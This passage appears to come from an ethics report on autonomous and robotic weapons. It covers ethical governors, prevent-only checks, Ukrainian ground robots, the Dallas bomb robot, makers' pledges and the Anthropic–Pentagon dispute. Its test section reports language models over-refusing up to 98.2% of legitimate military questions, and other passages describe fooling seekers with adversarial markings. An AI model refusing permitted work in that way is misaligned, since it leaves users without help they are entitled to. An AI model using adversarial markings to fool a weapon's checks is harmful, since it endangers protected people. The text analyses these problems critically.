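Their override logic is dangerous because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. The same signal means "stop" when the governor permits fire and "fire anyway" when it forbids it. Suppose an operator stops an attack, and a moment later the governor detects an ambulance and withdraws its permission. Under the logic as written, the operator's override now reverses that refusal, and the gun is free to fire unless the two-person check intervenes. Separate "stop" and "fire anyway" commands would remove this danger, much as a separate "fire" command might have saved Lieutenant White from the Patriot battery.

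### Would robots obey the law better than soldiers?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that a robot only has to be better than human soldiers, not perfect. It has no anger or wish for revenge. Like Riesen, he notes that a machine can hold its fire in doubtful cases, and he expects it to combine more sensor data than a person can. It might also record crimes by the soldiers beside it, and he thinks its presence alone might deter some of those crimes.

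His main evidence about soldiers is a survey by the US Army surgeon general's office. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. About 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels.

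These answers are disturbing, but they are weak evidence about unlawful shooting, because "mistreated" here meant needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. The comparison also depends on how often a robot would break the law, which the survey did not measure.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on deaths. It reports an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which forces committed to obeying the law harmed civilians. The vast majority were due to human error, when people missed signs that civilians were present or mistook them for fighters. A robot would not prevent most of these mistakes just by being free of anger. It would have to be better than people at recognising civilians.

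Critics focus most on whether the weapon can recognize the situations its rules cover. If its sensors miss 40% of surrenders, even a perfectly coded ban on shooting people who surrender won't protect the people in those cases. Holding fire by default helps when the software registers doubt, but not when it misidentifies a target with high confidence. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

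*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* replies that the difficulty depends on the task. It argues that a large red cross on a roof is easy to find, so a drone of Arkin's kind would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in 2015. Devitt and colleagues are less confident about emblems, because dust or darkness can hide them and an infrared sensor may not distinguish their colours. But the hospital had reported its location and was on the no-strike list, so a weapon that checked its aim point against that list would probably have stopped without seeing any emblem.

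People who surrender or fall wounded are not on any list, and *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most people the law protects wear no emblem. The defence of Arkin therefore works much better for marked buildings than for people. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rightly objects that critics treat reliability as one simple measure, but if each task were tested separately, recognising surrender would still be the hardest test to pass.

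Rules also cannot cover every contingency, as *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* concedes. It proposes machines that learn moral habits from examples. Arkin objects that nobody could then inspect the reasons for a decision or reliably predict the next one. That objection seems decisive for a weapon, since reviewers would lose the governor's main advantage, which is that they can read its rules.

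### A weapon that can only prevent attacks

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a more modest design in which people choose every target and the weapon's software can only cancel an attack. A missile might abort if its seeker detects a red cross that the strike's planners had not expected. The software has a short, fixed list of things to avoid, such as protected symbols, protected sites and signs of surrender, and does not assess proportionality.

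The difference matters when either design fails to recognize a protected person. An autonomous weapon with a governor can then kill that person without any human having chosen to, while a weapon with a prevent-only check does what it would have done without the check.

Suppose commanders order 100 attacks, 5 of them mistakenly on protected sites. The check recognises 60% of protected sites and wrongly blocks 2% of the other attacks. It therefore cuts wrongful attacks from 5 to 2 and blocks about two lawful ones. Missing 40% of protected sites would be unacceptable in the main safeguard on an autonomous gun, but the check is worth having as an addition to human judgement.

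The benefit of such a check could disappear if people relied on it and took less care. If it catches a share *r* of wrongful attacks, the benefit is gone once commanders order 1/(1 − *r*) times as many wrongful attacks as before. With *r* at 60%, they would have to order two and a half times as many. With *r* at 10%, an increase of about 11% would be enough, and any larger increase would let through more wrongful attacks than having no check at all.

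Scholz and Galliott claim in *AI in Weapons* that a weapon built to refuse unlawful attacks will never take action to harm protected people. That claim is too strong. If a missile's software fails to recognise the protective emblem on a hospital, the missile will still hit the hospital. A missile that aborts in flight can also harm people where it lands, so its designers must find an unoccupied place for it to come down.

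### What an enemy can do with red paint

If a weapon won't fire on a red cross, an enemy can paint one on an ammunition truck. The law forbids this, but not every army obeys it. Galliott and Scholz answer that their weapon reacts only to *unexpected* protected signs. Once the people choosing targets have established that an emblem is false, they can mark it as expected, and the system logs that decision.

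This deals with known fakes, but a careless commander could bypass the check by marking every emblem as expected. It also would not protect a hospital whose emblem the planners had seen and wrongly dismissed as fake. Someone who did not choose the target should confirm that an emblem is false.

An enemy could also use patterns that affect only the machine, perhaps a cross that a seeker detects but people cannot see, or marks that hide a real cross from the seeker. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which altered stop signs fooled an image classifier every time. Another team found that a different kind of software, which first locates the sign in the picture, read the same signs correctly. That is reassuring about those signs, but it does not prove that a weapon's seeker can't be fooled. Galliott and Scholz want states to share images and code so that everyone can test the software,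 though sharing would also help people looking for weaknesses.

Devitt and colleagues propose a network through which hospitals and aid workers could send verifiable reports of their positions, which would be harder to fake than painted markings. The network would mainly prevent mistaken strikes by forces that want to avoid hospitals. The same paper cites evidence that Russia and Syria intentionally attacked medical facilities, and an attacker with that intent would build weapons that don't check the reports.

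### Should a machine be able to disobey?

Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and Arkin and colleagues say the same should "unequivocally" hold for an autonomous weapon. But a soldier who refuses has looked at the situation, while a machine applies a rule that someone wrote months earlier. Refusal therefore moves some power from the officer to whoever writes and updates the rules. A supplier's contractual limits on use raise the same issue. One bad rule can disable every copy of the weapon at once, and an enemy who gains access to the rules could disarm an army.

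How much this weakens human control depends on what the control is for. Its main purpose is to ensure that nobody dies in an attack that no person has judged, and a blocked attack kills nobody directly. The officer can still stop the weapon from firing but can't override its refusal. That refusal can still lead to deaths. For example, if attackers paint a red cross on the armoured car heading for the camp, the sentries may die because the gun stayed locked.

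Designers can choose among a hard stop, a warning, and a refusal that a named person can override.

| | Hard stop | Warning | Override by a named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is unlawful and the software detects it | The weapon does not fire | The operator may fire anyway | The weapon fires only if someone accepts responsibility |
| The order is lawful and the detection is false | The army loses the attack | The operator loses a moment | The attack waits for the named person |
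| Likely abuse | Enemies copy protected signs | Operators dismiss warnings by habit | Superiors sign whatever they receive |

Warnings are least reliable in armies that rarely give unlawful orders. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the software again catches 60% of unlawful orders and wrongly flags 2% of lawful ones. For every 1,000 orders, it will produce about 20 false warnings and 0.6 correct ones, so about one warning in 34 will be correct. Operators will soon learn to dismiss them. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that automation bias and institutional incentives already undermine human checks that formally satisfy the requirement.

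An override suits planned strikes, where there is time to contact the person who can approve it. It also allows for cases where the rule is too simple. For example, a hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy and ignore a warning to stop. But an operator and an immediate superior share the same information and pressure. This and the survey answers about reporting comrades are good reasons to choose at least one of the two people from outside the unit.

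At the road, a soldier has less than 36 seconds, so two people will rarely have time to think through an override. A hard stop with no override is easier to justify there, provided that a soldier with another weapon can still defend the camp.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring several permissions from the start. For certain classes of attack, a system could use force only if every designated officer's separate legal check allowed it, so one compromised component could not authorise an attack. More checks mean more false refusals. Three independent checks that each wrongly block 2% of lawful attacks would together block about 6%. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

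### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on the governor's basic idea has not involved real combat. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model that constrains a system while it runs. It covers autonomous systems in general and provides a validated scenario for other researchers to use. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) considers an autonomous weapon, but uses a simulated copy in an invented case. Its method derives weights for different ethical attributes, which is riskier than Arkin's prohibitions if a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another.

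Armed forces are considering using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for planning, and other researchers have tested whether these models refuse unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which eight models received 322 requests to help break humanitarian law. Most models refused more than 90% of the requests, but the violations were obvious, such as targeting civilians, and the paper calls the refusals fragile. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that refusing explicit violations may not be enough, because real conflicts also have grey zones.

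Models did worse on harder cases. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, including human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. The leading closed models mostly stayed within the law, but small models broke it in nearly 70% of cases. The small models' results matter because a weapon cut off from its base has to run its software on its own small computer. Asking models to set out their reasoning first reduced violations, though at the road this would use some of the 36 seconds.

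Refusing too much is also a problem. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found models that rejected up to 98.2% of legitimate military questions, and a model that refuses nearly everything is useless to a soldier. The remedy is for models to distinguish lawful requests from unlawful ones. The paper's conclusion that military models should refuse nothing is therefore too strong.

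All the language-model studies measured either answers to written questions or decisions in simulations, so they provide little evidence about whether a system using a gun-mounted camera could recognise a surrender in the rain.

### The two designs under the seven questions

| Question | Governor on an autonomous weapon | Prevent-only check on a weapon people aim |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm justified and minimised? | Only in part, because the search accepts the first weapon that passes | The check can reduce harm, if commanders stay as careful as before |
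| Have designers tested and disclosed the limits? | The simulations tested the logic but not recognition | Galliott and Scholz offer a concept, though a short list of signs is easier to test |
| Do foreign civilians count fully? | Only if the software recognises them | Yes, if the people choosing targets also look for them |
| Can engineers object and be heard? | Depends on the organisation, though written rules give them something specific to dispute | The same |
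| Can someone foresee and limit the effects? | People can read the rules but cannot foresee every recognition error | As well as for the same weapon without the check |
| Does an identifiable person judge and answer for it? | Someone accepts the mission, but nobody judges each target | The person who ordered the attack |
| Does it avoid selecting people by sensor alone? | No, if the weapon targets people | Yes, because the sensor can only spare them |

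The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and that ban would include weapons fitted with a governor. The governor's prohibitions could still be useful on other weapons, and Arkin and colleagues suggest that the responsibility advisor might also work with remotely operated robots. For the road guard, an engineer could keep the prohibitions, remove the obligations to attack, and fit the modified governor to a gun that a soldier aims and fires. The soldier would have to judge every shot, and the software could stop some of the bad ones.

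## Can military robots be kept to work other than fighting?

An unarmed robot needs no approval button or software to block unlawful shots. Ground robots in Ukraine already do mostly unarmed work. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade about 95% of ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. But a robot that can carry water to a trench can usually carry a machine gun there too, so its role may depend on how its owner chooses to use it each day.

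### What the robots do and whom they protect

An operator controls almost everything a bomb-disposal robot does. The operator steers it to a suspicious object while watching through its camera, then uses its arm to move the object or place a small charge beside it. The robot protects the technician who would otherwise have to walk up to the bomb.

Mine-clearing robots protect the soldiers who would otherwise search the ground and the farmers who later use it. However, Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025) lists both defusing and planting mines among the jobs of Ukraine's ground robots. Planting mines is not a restricted role, because a mine is itself an autonomous weapon.

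Supply robots carry loads of 200 to 300 kg, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026). They cross the last few kilometres to the front, where trucks are too exposed, which protects the soldiers who would otherwise drive or carry the load. Some robots can navigate on their own. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a navigation module that looks for a route or for other vehicles' tracks, checks whether the ground is passable, and follows preset instructions if the robot gets stuck. The module assesses an obstacle's size and nature without identifying exactly what it is.

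Navigation is much easier than targeting. A supply robot that mistakes a fallen tree for a wrecked car can still steer around it, but a gun that mistakes a tractor for an armoured car may kill a farmer. An unarmed robot can still hurt people, so designers should test whether it stops for a wounded man lying on the track at night.

The module's manufacturer, Tencore, says its test in August 2026 was the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots. *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (UA.News, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian regiment makes a similar claim for a robot that drove nearly 20 km without an operator's intervention. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand. Tencore is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, communications or satellite navigation.

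Evacuation robots mainly lower the rescuers' risk. Soldiers carrying a casualty move slowly and close together, which makes them prime targets for drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine’s drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* (2026). But Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces told Glavcom that most of these robots carry the patient in the open, and that some patients have had to shoot at drones themselves. Patients can also lose a limb on a long ride because nobody on board can loosen a tourniquet.

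Without robots, many of these patients would not be evacuated at all. Bidochko describes a soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him back alive, and sending seven human rescue teams instead would have been indefensible.

Plis adds that robots often take ammunition forward and bring the wounded back on the same trip. This makes their legal status unclear, because Additional Protocol I protects medical vehicles only while an army uses them exclusively for medical work. Russia may lawfully attack a robot delivering shells, but must spare a wounded passenger who has stopped fighting. Separate, marked evacuation robots would have a clearer legal claim to protection, though in practice they would be safer only if the enemy respected the markings.

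### How many missions, and who counts them?

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives 7,511 supply and evacuation missions for January 2026 and 25,143 for August, with an increase every month. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives a total of 31,398 for October, about one every 85 seconds.

These figures come from Delta, the armed forces' battlefield software, which logs successful missions. Units earn points for these missions and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Because only successes are counted, the figures don't show how many robots fail to arrive. It is also unclear which missions count. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 7,000 missions in January* called that month's missions "combat and logistics", while later statements call them logistics and evacuation.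 The ministry publishes totals rather than the logs behind them, so outsiders can't check whether the totals are accurate or what they include.

Official counts in this war can differ widely. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's separate count was only 3,213, although it went back to 2022. The exact totals are less trustworthy than the growth in Ukrainian missions, which is probably real, since the 3rd Assault Brigade separately reports that its robots' monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons to 300 in a year.

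Most of the missions are supply runs. Plis puts the robots' share of medical evacuations at the front at 0.25–0.3%, yet the 3rd Assault Brigade says robots carry out all its battlefield evacuations. Ukraine has roughly a hundred brigades, so if one average brigade used robots for all its evacuations, that alone would bring the share to about 1%. The two figures probably measure different things, since the brigade's count includes the dead and may cover only the first stretch from the trench.

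### When is reconnaissance part of an attack?

A reconnaissance robot protects the scout who would otherwise go forward, and it may carry a camera and no weapons. But finding and identifying a target are the first steps of an attack. At the Ukrainian crossroads, the drones overhead were used only for observation, yet the remote gunner relied on them to know when to fire.

Banning robots from reconnaissance would be a mistake, because a camera that finds an armoured car can also reveal the ambulance behind it. A workable test is whether anyone will use the robot's output to choose or aim at a target. If not, the robot is restricted to work other than fighting. Otherwise it is part of an attack, and it then matters whether a person checks its report against other evidence before anyone fires.

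| The robot's task | What must still happen before an attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clears mines from the road | Soldiers decide to attack, using nothing the robot recorded | Restricted role |
| Carries ammunition | A soldier chooses a target and fires | Restricted role, though it supports the fighting |
| Films the road and sounds an alarm | A soldier goes to look and decides what to do | Restricted role, if the soldier really looks |
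| Sends a vehicle's label and position to a gun crew | The crew decides to fire | Part of an attack, and dangerous if the crew checks nothing else |
| Sends the same data to a gun that fires automatically | Nothing | Part of an autonomous weapon |

Engineers can design a guard robot so that its data is of little use for targeting. An alarm that reports a vehicle's position to within 500 metres is precise enough to alert sentries but not to aim a gun. Engineers can also make the robot delete its recordings each morning, since film collected to protect the camp could later be used to train targeting software. An army will often want more precise tracking, and may have good reasons, but if the robot provides it, the army's engineers should test the robot as part of a weapon.

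### The bomb-disposal robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas and wounded seven. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016) describes how police cornered Johnson in a building, exchanged fire with him and negotiated for hours without success. The police chief, David Brown, then asked for a plan that would not endanger more officers. His team used a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot to place a pound of C-4 explosive behind a wall next to Johnson, and the explosion killed him.

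Brown said his officers improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found no sign in the department's 12 pages of training papers that police had considered arming the robot before. Brown said the decision "wasn't an ethical dilemma for me" (KERA News, 2018). A grand jury later declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

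The killing may well have been justified. A person made every decision, and one expert James quotes saw no fundamental ethical difference from using a sniper rifle. But the case is discouraging evidence about restricted roles, because the officers didn't need to add a gun or rewrite any software. They could use the arm, which was built to place small charges beside bombs, to place a larger charge near a man.

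Robots used for other military work have also been fitted with weapons. Snopes' *Dallas shooting suspect killed by bomb robot* (2016) mentions American military bomb-disposal robots with machine guns. The military said the guns were for shooting suspected explosives. In Ukraine, Tencore's TerMIT robot delivers supplies and evacuates the wounded, but Militarnyi also shows one with a combat module.

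### Six companies promise not to arm their robots

In October 2022, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree publicly pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the related software, and not to support others who do. In the pledge, reproduced in I-Connect007's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), they also promise to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They say they do not object to existing technologies that states use for defence and law enforcement.

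The pledge has not kept weapons off Unitree's robots. In May 2024, China displayed a robot dog with a gun on its back during an exercise in Cambodia, and OODA Loop's *Gun-toting robot dog fetches attention at Chinese military drills* (2024) reports that it appeared to be Unitree's. Chinese state television has also shown a modified Unitree B1 firing an assault rifle, according to The Standard's *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a Reuters report. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use.

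Unitree may not have broken its pledge, since the army could have bought the robots and armed them itself. The company sold 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and its Go2 model costs about $1,600, so it could hardly investigate every buyer. But if Unitree did not help, that is almost as worrying, because it means the pledge can fail even when every signatory keeps it.

From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for some legged robots, including those that weigh at least 80 kg or can reach 20 km/h. *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți* (2026) notes that many of Unitree's smaller models may not need a licence. Export licences also do not stop China's own army from arming the robots.

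Boston Dynamics has done more to enforce its promise. Its terms forbid customers to use its Spot robot as a weapon or to harm or intimidate people. If a customer breaks them, the company can void the warranty, stop software updates, end the licence or sue, according to Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal*. In that deal, a supplier is to provide the US immigration agency with four modified Spots for inspecting tunnels and other dangerous places. The robots are unarmed, but more than 300 employees signed a petition against the deal. They object even to unarmed work if it helps an agency do things they oppose, and a ban on weapons does not cover such work.

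### Can engineers make a robot hard to arm?

| Measure | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No mounting points | Quick attachment of a heavy gun that needs a steady base | Straps, a new frame, or an explosive in the robot's gripper |
| Locked software | An owner adding targeting software to the robot's own computer | A weapon module with its own computer, or replacement of the robot's |
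| No fire-control interface, the connection through which a robot's computer aims and fires a weapon | Easy integration of the robot's sensors with a gun | A gun with its own camera, radio and trigger |
| A maker's promise | Arming by the maker, and knowing help to others | Arming by buyers, or by companies that never promised |
| Sales terms | Misuse by customers who need updates, repairs or a good reputation | Misuse by secret users, second-hand buyers or an army that ignores lawsuits |

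Technical barriers work best against people with little time or skill. Suppose engineers need 200 hours to defeat the locks on the first robot and one hour for each additional robot. A hobbyist with one robot will probably give up, but an army with 1,000 robots needs about 1,200 hours, or about 1.2 hours per robot.

The barriers can also conflict with the robot's proper work. A supply robot needs a strong deck and fixings for 300 kg of cargo, which can also hold a machine gun, and a bomb-disposal robot needs an arm. These robots do not need a fire-control interface for their work, so they should be built without one by default, although this would have made no difference in Dallas.

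Promises and sales terms can prohibit uses that hardware cannot detect, such as intimidation, but someone has to discover violations and be willing to act on them. Adding technical barriers helps, because a customer who has broken through one can't easily claim to have misunderstood the contract.

### Robots with less-lethal weapons

Boston Dynamics faced a borderline case when a police supplier wanted to fit its Spot robot with flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. According to Semafor's *Worker backlash over ‘flash bang’ grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*, former employees said the company's ethics committee approved the sale at first, partly because the robot could make dangerous situations safer for police. Staff then protested that the company couldn't control how police would use the robot. One cited a raid in which a flash-bang landed in a toddler's crib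 and critically injured the child.

The company cancelled the sale, saying it risked undermining the pledge. It also said the terms had banned using the robot against protests and limited it to incidents involving hostages or armed or barricaded suspects.

A robot that delivers a flash-bang instead of a pound of C-4 could save a life. But a flash-bang is still a use of force, so the robot falls outside a restricted role, and the mechanism that releases it could probably release something deadlier. The fictional company in ACM's case study moved from tear gas to lethal weapons in much this way. Engineers should therefore treat a less-lethal robot as a weapon and require a person to approve each use.

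Armies have fewer nonlethal options than police. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, so the robot at the camp's road could not use it on attackers. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a barrier, a floodlight and a loudspeaker, would often be enough to stop a farmer.

### Does protecting soldiers make war easier to start?

Olsthoorn reports the worry that commanders attack more readily when they risk no soldiers. This could apply to unarmed robots too. Some experts James cites had the same fear about police after Dallas. Supply robots also help armies attack. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) reports that the commander of Artan, a Ukrainian special unit, said they free forces for offensive action.

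Riesen replies that the same objection applies to anything that makes fighting safer, which is convincing for evacuation. Nobody wants soldiers to go without helmets or field hospitals to make politicians more cautious about war. The Geneva Conventions already require armies to take all possible measures to collect the wounded, and it would be cruel to leave soldiers to die in order to discourage war.

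The reply is weaker for machines that replace soldiers altogether. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government considering an invasion expects to lose 100 soldiers, 30 of them while moving supplies or casualties. If unarmed robots prevent 20 of those 30 deaths, the expected toll falls to 80, which will change few governments' minds. Armed robots could also prevent many of the other 70 deaths, and a government that expects to lose almost nobody may be much more willing to invade. The objection therefore counts more against remotely operated guns than against robotic stretchers, though the real size of the effect is unknown.

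### Unarmed roles under the seven questions

| Question | Clearance, supply and evacuation | Reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm justified and minimised? | Usually, because the robot uses no force, though ammunition supports other people's attacks | Depends on the attacks that use its reports |
| Have designers tested and disclosed the limits? | Tests must cover lost links, people on the track and long journeys with a patient | Tests must also cover misidentification |
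| Do foreign civilians count fully? | Yes, if the robot avoids them, and mine clearance can benefit them directly | Yes, if it looks for civilians as carefully as for targets |
| Can engineers object and be heard? | Depends on the organisation, and engineers need to hear about later plans to arm the robot | The same, and they need to know who receives the data |
| Can someone foresee and limit the effects? | Fairly well, until someone arms the robot | Only if someone controls what happens to the data |
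| Does an identifiable person judge and answer for it? | The operator or the officer who sends it | The person who orders an attack, who should record what else they checked |
| Does it avoid selecting people by sensor alone? | Yes | Only if a person examines anyone it reports before an attack |

An unarmed robot at the camp's road could search for bombs and warn of approaching vehicles while the sentries wait behind a wall instead of at the roadside. The sentries would still have to come out and fight if attackers arrived. After the first such attack, the army will be tempted to put a gun on the robot, so the robot's engineers should agree beforehand that arming it would make it a new weapon that needs its own tests and legal review.

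## Can engineers and companies set conditions on military use, and do the conditions hold?

Engineers can set conditions on their work, and companies can set conditions on how customers use their products. One such condition is an agreement that a robot will stay unarmed. An army may reject the conditions and buy from someone else, or accept them and then secretly break them.

### From one engineer to a whole company

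An engineer who objects to a weapon can refuse to work on it, as Engineer Z did with munitions. But colleagues will usually finish the design, so the refusal does little for the farmers on the camp's road unless the engineer has a rare skill.

Other engineers agree to work only on safety or testing. On the road guard, such an engineer would measure how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured car, but would not help it aim. The two jobs are hard to separate, because an army will probably use a gun more once its error rate falls. The tests also protect nobody if managers can ignore them, so before accepting the job, the engineer should get a written agreement on who will read the results and what error rate will stop delivery.

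Reporting a concern can achieve more than refusing to do the work if the person who hears it can act on it. On a classified project, that person should be an inspector with security clearance who doesn't answer to the managers waiting for delivery.

Companies have stronger tools. Besides writing limits into a contract or building them into the machine, a company can release a product in stages. It might first sell the road guard as an unarmed alarm. Once tests show that the camera works at dusk, it might add a gun that a soldier fires, and it would consider more autonomy only after further tests. But an army that has bought 500 robots will press for the next stage, and so will the company's sales staff. The company should therefore decide what test results it requires for each stage before it sells the first robot.

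### Would someone worse do the work?

Engineers who stay on a project they dislike often say that if they refused, someone worse would do it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams examined this argument in 1973 through an invented chemist, George, who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague says that if George declines, the post will go to a rival with no scruples who will speed up the research.

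If only results count, George should take the job, because his family gains an income and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent the rival from doing as for what he does himself. It also attacks George's integrity, Williams argued, by requiring him to set aside the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that useful.

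Williams thought other considerations can outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it. Jim knows who will die and when, whereas George has only his colleague's guess about how a rival will behave.

An engineer can examine that guess. Let *q* be the chance that someone else does the work if the engineer refuses, *H* the number of wrongful deaths if the replacement does it, and *h* the number if the engineer does it. Leaving aside any lives the weapon saves, refusing leads to more deaths only if *q* is greater than *h*/*H*. For the argument to hold, an engineer who would cut wrongful deaths from 10 to 8 must be more than 80% sure of being replaced, while one who would cut them from 10 to 2 need only be more than 20% sure. The argument is therefore weakest for people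 who would do the job much as their replacement would, though they can use it as easily as anyone else.

George would make a difference mainly by working without enthusiasm, and he would have to hide this from his employer. The codes require engineers to be honest and faithful agents, which rules out that plan. Someone who joins the road guard project to test it can make a difference openly, by doing the job well.

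Engineers who accept military work because they assume someone else would do it anyway help make that assumption true. If ten engineers could do the work and each reasons this way, the first one asked accepts, but if all ten refused, the army would have to wait or change the design.

### Compromise or complicity

The American philosopher Martin Benjamin asked in *Splitting the Difference* (1990) how people can compromise on moral questions and keep their integrity. He understood integrity as a fit between a person's words, conduct and a fairly coherent and stable set of values. Most people have many values that can conflict, so a compromise may be more faithful to their values as a whole than a stand on one of them. Benjamin thought compromise was most appropriate when the facts are uncertain, the moral question is complex, the parties have to go on working together, and the decision can't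 wait.

The road case fits this description. Nobody knows exactly how many farmers the robot would endanger, the sentries and the farmers both have a claim to protection, and attackers may come tomorrow. An engineer who would prefer no gun at all might agree to build one that a soldier aims and fires. The engineer gives something up, but can say openly what it was and why protecting the sentries' lives justified it.

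Complicity means knowingly helping with a wrong. A compromise becomes complicity when engineers contribute to something they judge plainly wrong and get nothing in return that reduces the wrong. If managers file the tester's reports unread and deliver the robot anyway, the tester mainly gives the company an excuse, because it can tell critics that an independent-minded engineer examined the gun. Deciding beforehand what would be a reason to leave helps, because engineers who judge each small concession by itself can end up like ACM's fictional company, which started with bomb disposal and went on to build lethal weapons.

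Benjamin's account is limited because people with bad values can have integrity too. A designer who cares little about foreign civilians could agree to a dangerous gun without betraying any conviction. The account helps an engineer decide whether a compromise is honest, but someone also needs to check whether it is safe for the farmers.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used software to identify objects in drone video. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it said it would continue other work with the military. In February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development.

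The protest shows that engineers can change a large company's policy when many of them object together. But the pledge lasted less than seven years, and no customer or court could hold Google to it. Maven also continued without Google, as George's colleague would have predicted. Palantir built the Maven Smart System that American forces used against Iran. Nobody knows whether Google would have done the work more carefully.

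### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and the American company Anthropic tested whether a supplier can keep conditions that its customer no longer wants. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that can analyse documents, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using a government version in March 2025, under a policy whose broad restrictions would have ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It apparently did not object at the time, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

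That autumn, the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

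Anthropic justified its limit on weapons by saying that Claude could not yet do the work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Better technology could in principle remove that objection. On surveillance, the company feared that Claude would retrieve more information than anyone intended and so break laws that protect civil liberties. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that greater accuracy would not remove.

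The Pentagon refused to let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Arab News reports that government lawyers later argued that Anthropic's limits could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and risk disabling military systems during operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more measured case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

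The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded to one operation. RedState reports that tensions rose after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive mission abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to particular military operations. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic asked whether the contract covered the mission without opposing it, though a commander might take even that question as a first step toward a veto.

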